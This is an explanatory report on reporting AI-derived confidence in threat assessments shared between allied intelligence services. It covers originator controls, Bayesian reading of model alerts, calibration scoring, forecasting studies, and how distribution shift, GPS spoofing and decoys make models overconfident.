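# Reporting AI Confidence in Threat Assessments Shared Between Allied Intelligence Services

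## How allied services share assessments, and where AI enters

Intelligence sharing is the exchange of secret information, and of judgements drawn from it, between the intelligence services of friendly states. Much of it concerns threats, such as whether a neighbour is massing troops, a group is planning an attack or a missile unit is preparing to fire. A threat assessment is a judgement on such a question, with some indication of how sure the analysts are. The ally receiving it must decide how far to believe it, usually without access to the satellite images, intercepted messages or informants behind it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of producing these assessments, and the ally cannot see that software either.

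In *AI and expertise*, an essay the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published under a pen name, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person. Sharing between allies lengthens this chain of delegation, since a minister relies on a national service, which relies on a foreign one, which may now rely on an AI model.

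### What passes between allies

Allied services exchange raw reports, finished assessments and warnings. A raw report is the material itself, or close to it, such as an intercepted call, an image or an agent's account of a meeting. A finished assessment records what analysts think such material means after weighing it, and gives the reader much less to check. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, drew on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts from the United States and allied countries. One former official valued raw material because it lets agencies "check each other's homework".

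Allies share warnings faster than other intelligence. Byman notes that the US military command for the Middle East shared information on Iranian ballistic missiles to help Israel defeat Iran's attacks in April and October 2024. When a warning is automated, a sensor or a model raises the alert and the system sends it on with little or no human rewriting.

The closest arrangement is the Five Eyes, which joins the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of an Anglo-American agreement on communications intelligence, which NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* dates to 5 March 1946. According to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the members by default share all the signals intelligence they gather, meaning intercepted communications and other emissions. A senior British official told Byman that readers in London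 and Washington seldom know which of the two countries produced a report. This reflects well on the partnership, but readers who do not know where a report came from also cannot tell whether another report is independent of it.

NATO is larger and looser. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence in the Age of New Global Alliances* counted more than 75 intelligence and security services across the alliance when it had 30 members; it now has 32. NATO owns some surveillance aircraft, but its members control most other collection. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* promotes a "responsibility to share" over the older "need to know", but says allies will not automatically share everything. Byman's findings suggest that allies hold back because members of a large group tend to share only what they would trust the least trusted member to see. Multilateral channels therefore often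 carry broad reports with the detail removed.

For that reason services usually prefer bilateral liaison, a direct relationship between two countries, though it can be very lopsided. Byman cites a 2016 study which found that 85 percent of South Korea's signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea came from the United States, so South Korean analysts find it hard to challenge American findings that rest on those sources. Some in Seoul maintain that Washington once knowingly passed them a false report that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan. The accusation may be unfair, but a service that lacks its own satellites and intercepts has little to test it with and so remains suspicious.

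### Originator control and the third-party rule

Whatever the arrangement, the service that produced an assessment (the originating service) keeps control of it after sharing it with a partner that has no access to the data or model behind it (the receiving service). Under the third-party rule, the receiving service may not pass the material to anyone else without the originating service's consent. Agreements that contain the rule rarely become public, but Privacy International used a lawsuit to obtain one, a 1961 security agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. An annex to it bars the recipient from passing the information to any third government without the supplying government's prior consent, and from using it for any purpose other than the one for which it was supplied.

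American agencies apply a similar control through a marking called ORCON, for "originator controlled". ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires recipients to get permission before passing marked material on or taking investigative, operational or legal action on it. Originators must separate the substance of a report from anything about sources and methods. They often do this with a tearline, a cut-down version of the report that can go to more readers. The guidance allows up to three days to review a request for further release, or 24 hours when time is critical. Disclosure to foreign partners is less predictable, and one US official told Byman that the process can take a day or a month.

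Services have good reasons to restrict how partners use shared intelligence. A careless recipient can get an informant killed or make a satellite programme worth billions ineffective. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, one government argued that without the third-party rule states might refuse to share at all. According to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a chapter in a 2017 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the rule also stops a piece of intelligence from circulating so widely that recipients take its repetition as proof that it is reliable. But the same agency observes in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that services also invoke the rule to keep oversight bodies away from anything a foreign partner supplied, and that most parliamentary committees have no access to such material.

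The third-party rule restricts onward sharing of an assessment but does not forbid the recipient to inspect its basis. However, the originator removes sources and methods before release, and the recipient cannot then ask a third country's experts to examine what is left unless the originator agrees. Together, these two controls keep the recipient from properly checking the basis of the assessment.

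A detection model clearly counts as a "method". The American guidance allows the ORCON marking for methods that an adversary could defeat with countermeasures, and an adversary who knew which images a model misreads could arrange its vehicles to be misread. The same reasoning covers the model's training data and error rates. A receiving service needs the error rates most when judging an alert, but the originator has a legitimate reason to withhold them.

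### How far AI has entered

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that this happened in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. Defense One's wording is weaker and allows for the possibility that an analyst framed the question or checked the text. Neither outlet reported what the document was about or whether any ally received it.

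Ellis also said that the CIA expects to have AI "coworkers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported. They will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis promised that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But readers look for the likelihood in the key judgements at the head of an assessment, so software that drafts them affects the stated confidence even when an analyst has the last word. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an audience that there is no risk-free approach to new technology and that the agency cannot wait for one, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts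 AI*.

Allies have made few comparable public statements, and those are vaguer. Semafor notes that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024. In 2020, NATO's members endorsed a surveillance and reconnaissance strategy that includes AI among the technologies to develop. It is unknown how much of the intelligence shared between allies a model has already processed, but the pressure is towards more. Byman points out that manually releasing documents to foreign partners works poorly once AI is processing vast amounts of information, which is an argument for automating the release as well.

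### Trust in 2026

AI arrived when intelligence sharing between allies was already under strain. The United States had briefly cut off intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, and the United Kingdom and Canada had reportedly stopped sharing some information on suspected drug boats because they thought American strikes on the boats were unlawful. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026), a commentary from March, judged that such signals did not yet amount to a fundamental change. Six months later, the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) cited new intelligence bodies in Sweden and Japan as part of a trend towards autonomy. Most of this is commentary based on press reports, and the allies continued to share intelligence. In July the CIA was passing warnings about Russia to European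 allies, according to The Contrarian's otherwise gloomy *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026).

Those warnings led to an apparent public disagreement. US agencies assessed that Russia could be increasingly willing to authorise provocative actions on NATO territory, according to CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions*. In late August, after Ratcliffe visited Moscow, a senior EU official said that European services saw no sign of a planned military attack, according to The Straits Times' *No signs Russia prepping military attack on NATO countries, says EU official* (2026). By 21 September, European intelligence chiefs were also warning that Russia could test NATO within months, as reported in Ynet's *European intelligence chiefs warn Russia could test NATO within months* (2026).

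Part of the disagreement seems to arise because the two sides were predicting different events. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 27, 2026* (2026) records that Baltic governments distinguished a raised risk of drone incursions and sabotage from an imminent large-scale invasion. A high probability of provocation is compatible with a low probability of invasion. If an assessment does not specify the event it predicts, allies may argue about the probability when they are really thinking of different events.

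### What a stated probability means

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated service assigns a 70% probability are true. Judging calibration requires a long series of claims and a formula for scoring them, because one claim is not enough to tell whether a service is well calibrated.

An event's base rate is how often it normally occurs. If a garrison's launchers prepare to move on one day in fifty, the base rate is 2%, which is the sensible estimate for a given day before anyone considers new evidence.

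The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not real. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two cases, because it is equally likely in both.

In intelligence standards, likelihood means the judged probability that a statement is true or that an event will occur. Analytic confidence is a separate rating of how sound the basis for that judgement is, given as high, moderate or low. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate for a coup in a country where they have no good sources.

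Bayes' rule joins the base rate to the evidence. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what a reasonable person should believe after seeing the evidence.

### An alert at a missile garrison

Suppose Service A runs a model that monitors satellite images of a foreign missile garrison. On 2% of days, the launchers prepare to move. The model raises an alert on 90% of those days and a false alert on 5% of quiet days. One morning it raises an alert, and Service A tells its ally, Service B, which has no access to the images or the model.

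An alert has a probability of 0.90 if the launchers are preparing and 0.05 if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18 / (18 + 49), or about 27%.

Counting days gives the same answer. Over 1,000 typical days the model would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
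|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers preparing | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Quiet | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alerts, 18 are real. An alert raises the probability of real preparations from 2% to 27%, so Service B should take it seriously, even though nearly three alerts in four are false. The 90% in the model's specification is the share of real preparations that it catches, but people easily mistake it for the chance that an alert is real.

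The 27% also depends on Service A's base rate of 2%. If Service B has grounds to think during a crisis that the launchers now prepare on 10% of days, and the model's detection and false-alert rates haven't changed, the prior odds become 1 to 9. The same alert then raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Service B can calculate this only if Service A has shared the likelihood ratio, the two rates behind it, or the 2% base rate along with the 27%.

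Analytic confidence is separate from the 27% figure and depends on the evidence behind it. If Service A estimated its rates from ten years of clear images, it could reasonably attach high confidence to the 27%. If it had only one cloudy winter of images, the same figure would deserve low confidence, even though the arithmetic would be identical.

This 27% can become inaccurate or be misread at many points between the model and a minister in Service B's capital. The rates of 90% and 5% may not hold beyond the days on which Service A measured them. The garrison's commander can park decoys in the open, or weeks of cloud can leave the model with almost no usable data. An analyst has to put the figure into words, and a reader abroad may take those words to mean a different figure. At any handoff, meaning any step at which the assessment passes to another person, system or service, someone short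 of space can cut the base rate or the note that a model raised the alert. Service B may then hear of the same alert from another ally and take it for confirmation. A duty officer with ten minutes to decide may treat the alert as proof of the event. Service B sees only the text that arrives and has to work out from it whether any of this has happened.

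## How calibration is measured, and how analysts and AI systems score

Service B can judge Service A's 27% partly by Service A's record. If the model has raised many alerts and Service A has since learned which were real, about 27% of them should have been real. An assessment is "resolved" once it is known to be true or false. Researchers score collections of resolved assessments with a few standard formulas, several of which come from weather forecasting.

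### Scoring ten forecasts by hand

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

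The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the natural logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed, so lower is again better.

Suppose Service A's analysts made ten forecasts last year about the country that owns the missile garrison, using only the probabilities 20% and 80%.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
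|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 80% | No | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 80% | No | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 4 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

The two scores differ most when a forecaster has nearly ruled something out. If an invasion happens, an analyst who gave it 1% gets a squared error of 0.98, and a colleague who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and an analyst who said 0% gets an infinite one. The gap between 1% and 0.1% matters a good deal for rare threats because, under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence ten times as strong to reach the same conclusion as someone who starts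 at 1%.

### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. Take an analyst who believes 27% and considers stating some other figure, q. The expected Brier score is

0.27 × (1 − q)² + 0.73 × q² = (q − 0.27)² + 0.197

The analyst cannot change the 0.197, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The squared term is zero only if q is 27%, so stating a higher or lower figure makes the expected score worse. If the analyst states 90%, the expected score rises from 0.197 to 0.594.

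Some natural-looking formulas lack this property. If Service A scored its analysts on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the analyst who believes 27% would expect a penalty of 0.39 for forecasting 27% and 0.27 for forecasting 0%. Such a rule rewards people for rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

A proper scoring rule encourages people to report the probability they believe only if they care about their score. An analyst who expects more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm still has a reason to overstate the risk.

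### Splitting the score into its parts

A single Brier score does not show whether a forecaster is badly calibrated, bad at telling threats from non-threats, or working on hard questions. To separate these, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let b be the base rate across all the forecasts. In each group, let n be the number of forecasts, f the stated probability and r the share of events that happened. Then:

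Brier score = base-rate term − discrimination + calibration error

- base-rate term = b × (1 − b)
- discrimination = (1/N) × Σ n × (r − b)²
- calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n × (f − r)²

In the table, four in ten events happened, so the base-rate term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Events happened 20% of the time in the 20% group and 60% of the time in the 80% group. Both rates are 0.2 away from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The 20% forecasts were exactly calibrated. The 80% forecasts were 0.2 too high and make up half the list, so the calibration error is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. The score in the table is therefore 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22.

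A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Service A's points are at (20%, 20%) and (80%, 60%), and the second is below the diagonal because the analysts were overconfident at 80%. Expected calibration error, the usual measure in AI research, is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. For Service A, this is half of 0 plus half of 20, or 10 percentage points. When forecasters use many different probabilities, the evaluator has to group them into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel out.

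Neither the calibration error nor the diagram measures whether forecasts are useful. Someone who answered 40% to all ten questions would have a calibration error of zero, because 40% of the events happened. But their discrimination would also be zero, because they gave the same answer for events that happened and events that did not.

The problem is worse at the garrison, where the base rate is 2%. The table below compares a clerk who writes "2%" every morning with the model from the 1,000-day example. A reader who understands the model takes an alert to mean a 27% chance and silence to mean a 0.2% chance. A reader misled by the model's detection rate takes an alert to mean a 90% chance.

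| Forecast at the garrison | Base-rate term | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" every day | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Model, alert read as 27% | 0.0196 | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0152 |
| Model, alert read as 90% | 0.0196 | 0.0044 | 0.0267 | 0.0419 |

The clerk is perfectly calibrated but will never warn anyone. The model scores better than the clerk when readers interpret its output correctly, but the same model scores more than twice as badly as the clerk when they read its output as 90%. All three scores look excellent beside the analysts' 0.22, but only because quiet days are easy to predict. Comparing the Brier scores of two services is therefore misleading unless the events they forecast were about equally uncertain.

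Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The garrison model has a high AUC, 0.925, even though nearly three in four of its alerts are false. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reflect false alarms that arise because the threat is rare.

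### How Canadian analysts scored

Intelligence services seldom keep score this way. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, suggest that this is because analysts rarely use numbers, services do not routinely track outcomes, and some people may be nervous about what scoring would reveal.

The study was possible because the 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat used a nine-step scale to put numerical probabilities on most of their forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. The numbers appeared in internal versions of the reports but not in the finished ones. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had a number. Two experts from outside the division looked up what had happened and could clearly determine the outcome of 1,562 of these. A few further exclusions left 1,514.

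The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits as follows:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The base-rate term is the same as for the ten invented forecasts, so the two scores are comparable, and most of the difference between 0.22 and 0.074 comes from discrimination. The Canadian analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' AUC was 0.940 overall, 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for junior ones.

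The analysts were underconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast further from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less on new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, and a single wrong forecast at 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite.

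Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes think a professional norm of caution explains this, since analysts must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. They consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence, because overconfident analysts are wrong more often than their readers have been led to expect. I am less sure this holds for warnings, because a minister may not act on an underconfident forecast.

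The pattern held when the analysts used words instead of numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and translated phrases such as "likely" into probabilities. They found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The key judgements at the head of a report scored as well as the rest, so the analysts had not simply picked easy topics. But 1,609 of the forecasts, or 44%, used language too vague to score. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers supply their own meanings for the probability words.

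These data are unusually good, though they come from one government's strategic analysts. A base-rate term of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, far more than the 2% at the garrison.

### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

Service A can estimate the garrison model's error rates by counting its errors, because the model is an image detector. A language model drafts an assessment in prose, so its developers have to decide what to treat as its confidence.

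One option is to use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" can serve as the confidence. However, this is the probability that the model will write the word, which may differ from the probability that the statement is true. In longer answers, the probability is also spread over many wordings of the same claim. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that many commercial models do not give customers access to these probabilities.

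A simpler approach is to ask the model for an answer and for the probability that the answer is right. In a variant that works better, the model lists several candidate answers, including "none of the above", and divides 100% among them, which forces it to compare alternatives. The weakness of both versions is that a model may have learned a confident style of writing that has little to do with its accuracy.

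In repeated sampling, the user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how far the answers agree in meaning. This avoids relying on the model's description of its own confidence. Agreement suggests that the answer is reliable, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Users can also combine the two methods by asking the model to state its confidence as a number each time and averaging the results.

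Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's output, using four models and four sets of questions. The table gives their averages for open-ended questions, where the model states its own confidence once or in five samples.

| How the model states confidence | Calibration error, once | Calibration error, five samples | AUC, once | AUC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then gives a number | 23.5 points | 12.1 points | 0.72 | 0.81 |
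| Gives two answers with numbers | 21.0 points | 11.9 points | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Divides 100% among answers | 14.1 points | 8.6 points | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Uses words of confidence | 25.4 points | 14.6 points | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The averages conceal large differences. On hard questions that required several steps, the smallest model was right 26% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 64 points. On easier questions about a conversation, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time and had a calibration error of 1 point. Yet its AUC on those questions was 0.68, so its confidence figures did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, much like those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Wang and Zhang caution that better calibration in stronger models may largely reflect their higher accuracy.

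No method was best in every test. Repeated sampling helped on average but raised GPT-5-mini's calibration error on the conversation questions from 1 point to 11. A method that varies how cautious the model is told to be was among the best at discrimination on average, but its calibration error for GPT-5-mini on the same questions was 44 points. A service that changes its model or its prompt therefore has to measure calibration again. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) also found errors of up to 44% among five commercial models, which varied widely between them.

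Wang and Zhang tested four models that are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, and they used quiz questions with known answers rather than forecasts. The direction of the error still matters for allies, because Canadian analysts were underconfident, while language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes note that experienced readers may learn to correct for a source's habits, for instance by reading a cautious analyst's 75% as a higher probability. If a model gives the 75% instead and nobody tells the reader, the same correction makes the error worse.

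### Bots against professional forecasters

AI systems do much better in forecasting contests, where developers build elaborate programs around the models. The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series in which AI bots and paid human professionals answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

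The near tie applies to a select group of bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. According to Metaculus, the winner of the spring round searched several news and research services in parallel, consulted more than one model and combined the results of repeated runs. An intelligence service that asks a single model for a percentage should not expect the same accuracy.

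A second contest supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. It planned a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the conclusion. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably objects that short-term questions limit what such contests can show.

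### From public questions to threat warning

All the questions Metaculus scored in the spring round resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The short horizon may matter less than it seems, since Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts that resolved within six months and those that took up to about a year. Both results provide little evidence about warnings of events several years away.

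A bigger difference is the evidence available to the forecaster. A bot can search years of news about Tesla, and on many public questions it can also look up other forecasters' predictions or betting-market odds. There is no public market on whether a particular garrison will move its launchers tomorrow. Service A's model has to work from its own images, and the garrison's commander may stage what they show. Contests on public questions rarely include an opponent trying to fool the forecaster, so they cannot measure how much a model's calibration worsens when its data are forged.

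Threats are also rare. The spring comparison between bots and professionals used 99 questions. A sample of 99 days at the garrison would include about two with real preparations, far too few to tell a good warning system from the clerk.

Contest organisers write questions that will have a clear answer, but the Canadian experts could not clearly settle about a fifth of the numbered forecasts they checked. Warnings are also hard to score because they can change the outcome. One analyst quoted by MITRE, an American research organisation, argued that when a forecast event does not occur, this could be evidence that the forecast was either accurate or inaccurate. If Service B responds to an alert by visibly raising its readiness, the garrison's commander may cancel a launch he had planned. Service A can reduce this problem by forecasting the preparations instead of the launch, since later images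 may show whether the vehicles had begun to move before anyone reacted.

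## Why forged and sparse inputs make a model overconfident

The garrison model's error rates, and the 27% derived from them, apply to a new day only if that day resembles the days on which Service A tested the model. Conditions may have changed since the test, the garrison's commander may have staged what the satellite sees, or the test may have covered too few days to estimate the rates precisely. In all these cases the model raises alerts as before, so Service A has no obvious reason to stop reporting 27%.

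The right fix depends on the cause of the overconfidence. Testing on more days gives more precise rates, but it doesn't account for decoys that the commander first parks outside after the test has ended.

### When conditions change

Suppose Service A tested its model in summer. In winter, snow covers the garrison's sheds and fuel trucks, and the model raises false alerts on 15% of quiet days instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, and the probability that an alert is real falls to 6 / (6 + 49), or about 11%. Nobody has tried to deceive the model, but a reader who is still told 27% will expect more than twice as many alerts to be real as actually are.

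Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty perform under it. Recent tests still find large calibration errors. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), image classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches had a calibration error above 55 percentage points, although the paper's proposed correction often brought it below 15.

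*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) examined a signal closer to an alert, one that indicates when a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question about it. The signal's calibration error was 10 to 14 points on familiar material and 81 points on an outside benchmark. The signal was right in 14% of the benchmark cases with the threshold carried over from the familiar material, and in 87% with a threshold chosen for the benchmark. This improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because the two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the old threshold had put nearly every case in one class and the new threshold nearly every case in the other.

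Language models lose calibration too, though the measured losses are smaller. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on questions in some languages and tested them in others, roughly as happens when a service uses a model on intercepts in a language in which it has not tested the model. Token probabilities had an average calibration error of 14 points, compared with 8 for the paper's method. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as challenging.

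The error often runs towards overconfidence because a classifier divides 100% among the answers it has learned, here "preparing" and "quiet", and has no answer for an image unlike anything in its training. If snow-covered fuel trucks share enough features with launchers, the model can score them close to 100%. On easier material, a model can instead be too cautious. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) studied language models set to answer only when an error limit allowed it. When the system was tuned on easy questions and tested on hard ones, two of the models made errors at several times the permitted rate. The reverse made the system too cautious.

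If only the base rate has changed, Service A just needs new prior odds. If winter only brings more cloudy days, Service A can give more weight to the cloudy days in its old test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, gives two conditions for such reweighting. A given input must still mean what it did before, and the old data must include cases like the new ones. Service A cannot give more weight to snowy days if it never tested on any. Decoys violate the first condition, because a picture of a launcher in the open no longer means what it did before the decoys arrived.

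Fresh labelled cases, whose true answers someone has established, can repair more kinds of damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which 50 such cases recovered most of the lost calibration, and *Pause and Reflect* brought errors back within the limit with 25. But real preparations are so rare at the garrison that 50 days chosen at random would have a 36% chance of including none.

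### Forged positions at sea

Spoofed input is data that an adversary has forged or staged so that a sensor or model misreads it. Ship tracking is vulnerable to spoofing. Passenger ships and most large vessels must broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). They get the position from GPS, whose civilian signals usually have no encryption or authentication. Someone with a strong enough transmitter can therefore send false GPS signals, and every ship in range will calculate a false position and broadcast it. Jamming, by contrast, makes a receiver lose its position, so the crew and anyone tracking the ship can see that something is wrong.

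Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for false positions in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged ships that reported impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots or positions more than 5 km from the predicted course, then looked for areas where many ships did this together. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships and 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which show strong evidence of spoofing. Several hotspots were in expected places such as the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, but others were near the Canary Islands and in the Gulf of Mexico, where nobody had publicly reported spoofing.

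Fewer than 1% of the ships had such an episode, but forgery is concentrated in the waters that intelligence services care about most. A model's false-alert rate measured on all the world's shipping could therefore be far too low for the Black Sea. The count is also a lower bound. The method misses false positions within 5 km of the predicted course, so it doesn't catch a forger who keeps the false track plausible. It also misses episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference with a single ship.

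Forged data can also reach a model by accident. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that the false positions near Gaza may be spillover from air defence, although AIS data alone cannot confirm a motive. False positions can have physical consequences. In January 2025 their method detected false straight-line tracks in the Red Sea near Sudan. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there after its reported position showed the same pattern, and it stayed aground for more than five weeks.

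Adversaries can tamper with text as well. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested language models on manipulated inputs and found that attacks could seriously distort both the models' stated confidence and their answers. This matters to intelligence services because the people they watch write much of the text their language models process.

### Decoys at the garrison

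Suppose the garrison's commander parks convincing dummy launchers in the open on 5% of quiet days, or about 18 days a year. The model cannot tell them from real ones, so it raises an alert on 90% of the days when they are out. On the other quiet days it still raises a false alert 5% of the time. Its overall false-alert rate becomes

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 0.90 / 0.0925, or about 9.7. With prior odds of 1 to 49, the probability that an alert is real falls from 27% to about 17%. In 1,000 days, Service A now gets about 109 alerts instead of 67, but still only 18 are real.

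A better sensor helps less than one might hope. Let d be the model's detection rate, f its false-alert rate on ordinary quiet days and s the share of quiet days with decoys. Then:

likelihood ratio = d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Even if f is zero, the denominator is still s × d, so the ratio cannot exceed d / (s × d), which is 1/s. If decoys are out on 5% of quiet days, the ratio for any sensor they fool cannot exceed 20.

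The table compares Service A's model with a perfect sensor, which detects every preparation and raises false alerts only for decoys.

| Quiet days with decoys | Likelihood ratio, Service A's model | Chance its alert is real | Limit on the ratio (1/s) | Chance a perfect sensor's alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 27% | No limit | 100% |
| 1% | 15.4 | 24% | 100 | 67% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 17% | 20 | 29% |
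| 20% | 4.1 | 8% | 5 | 9% |

Decoys reduce the reliability of the best sensors the most. With decoys on one quiet day in five, replacing Service A's model with a perfect one would raise the probability that an alert is correct only from 8% to 9%. The money would be better spent on a sensor that detects something the decoys lack, such as the heat of a running engine, because decoys limit an alert's reliability only when it rests on evidence they reproduce.

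Service A might notice that alerts have become more frequent but could easily misread why. Suppose it corrects automatically for a changing base rate and assumes that the model's error rates have stayed the same. A rise from 67 to 109 alerts per 1,000 days would then imply that the launchers now prepare on 6.9% of days instead of 2%. The correction would raise the estimated probability that each alert is correct to 57%, when the true probability has fallen to 17%. It fails because, as *Have I Seen Enough?* points out, methods that estimate a new base rate without labelled cases rely on how often the model gives a positive answer, and those answers have become unreliable.

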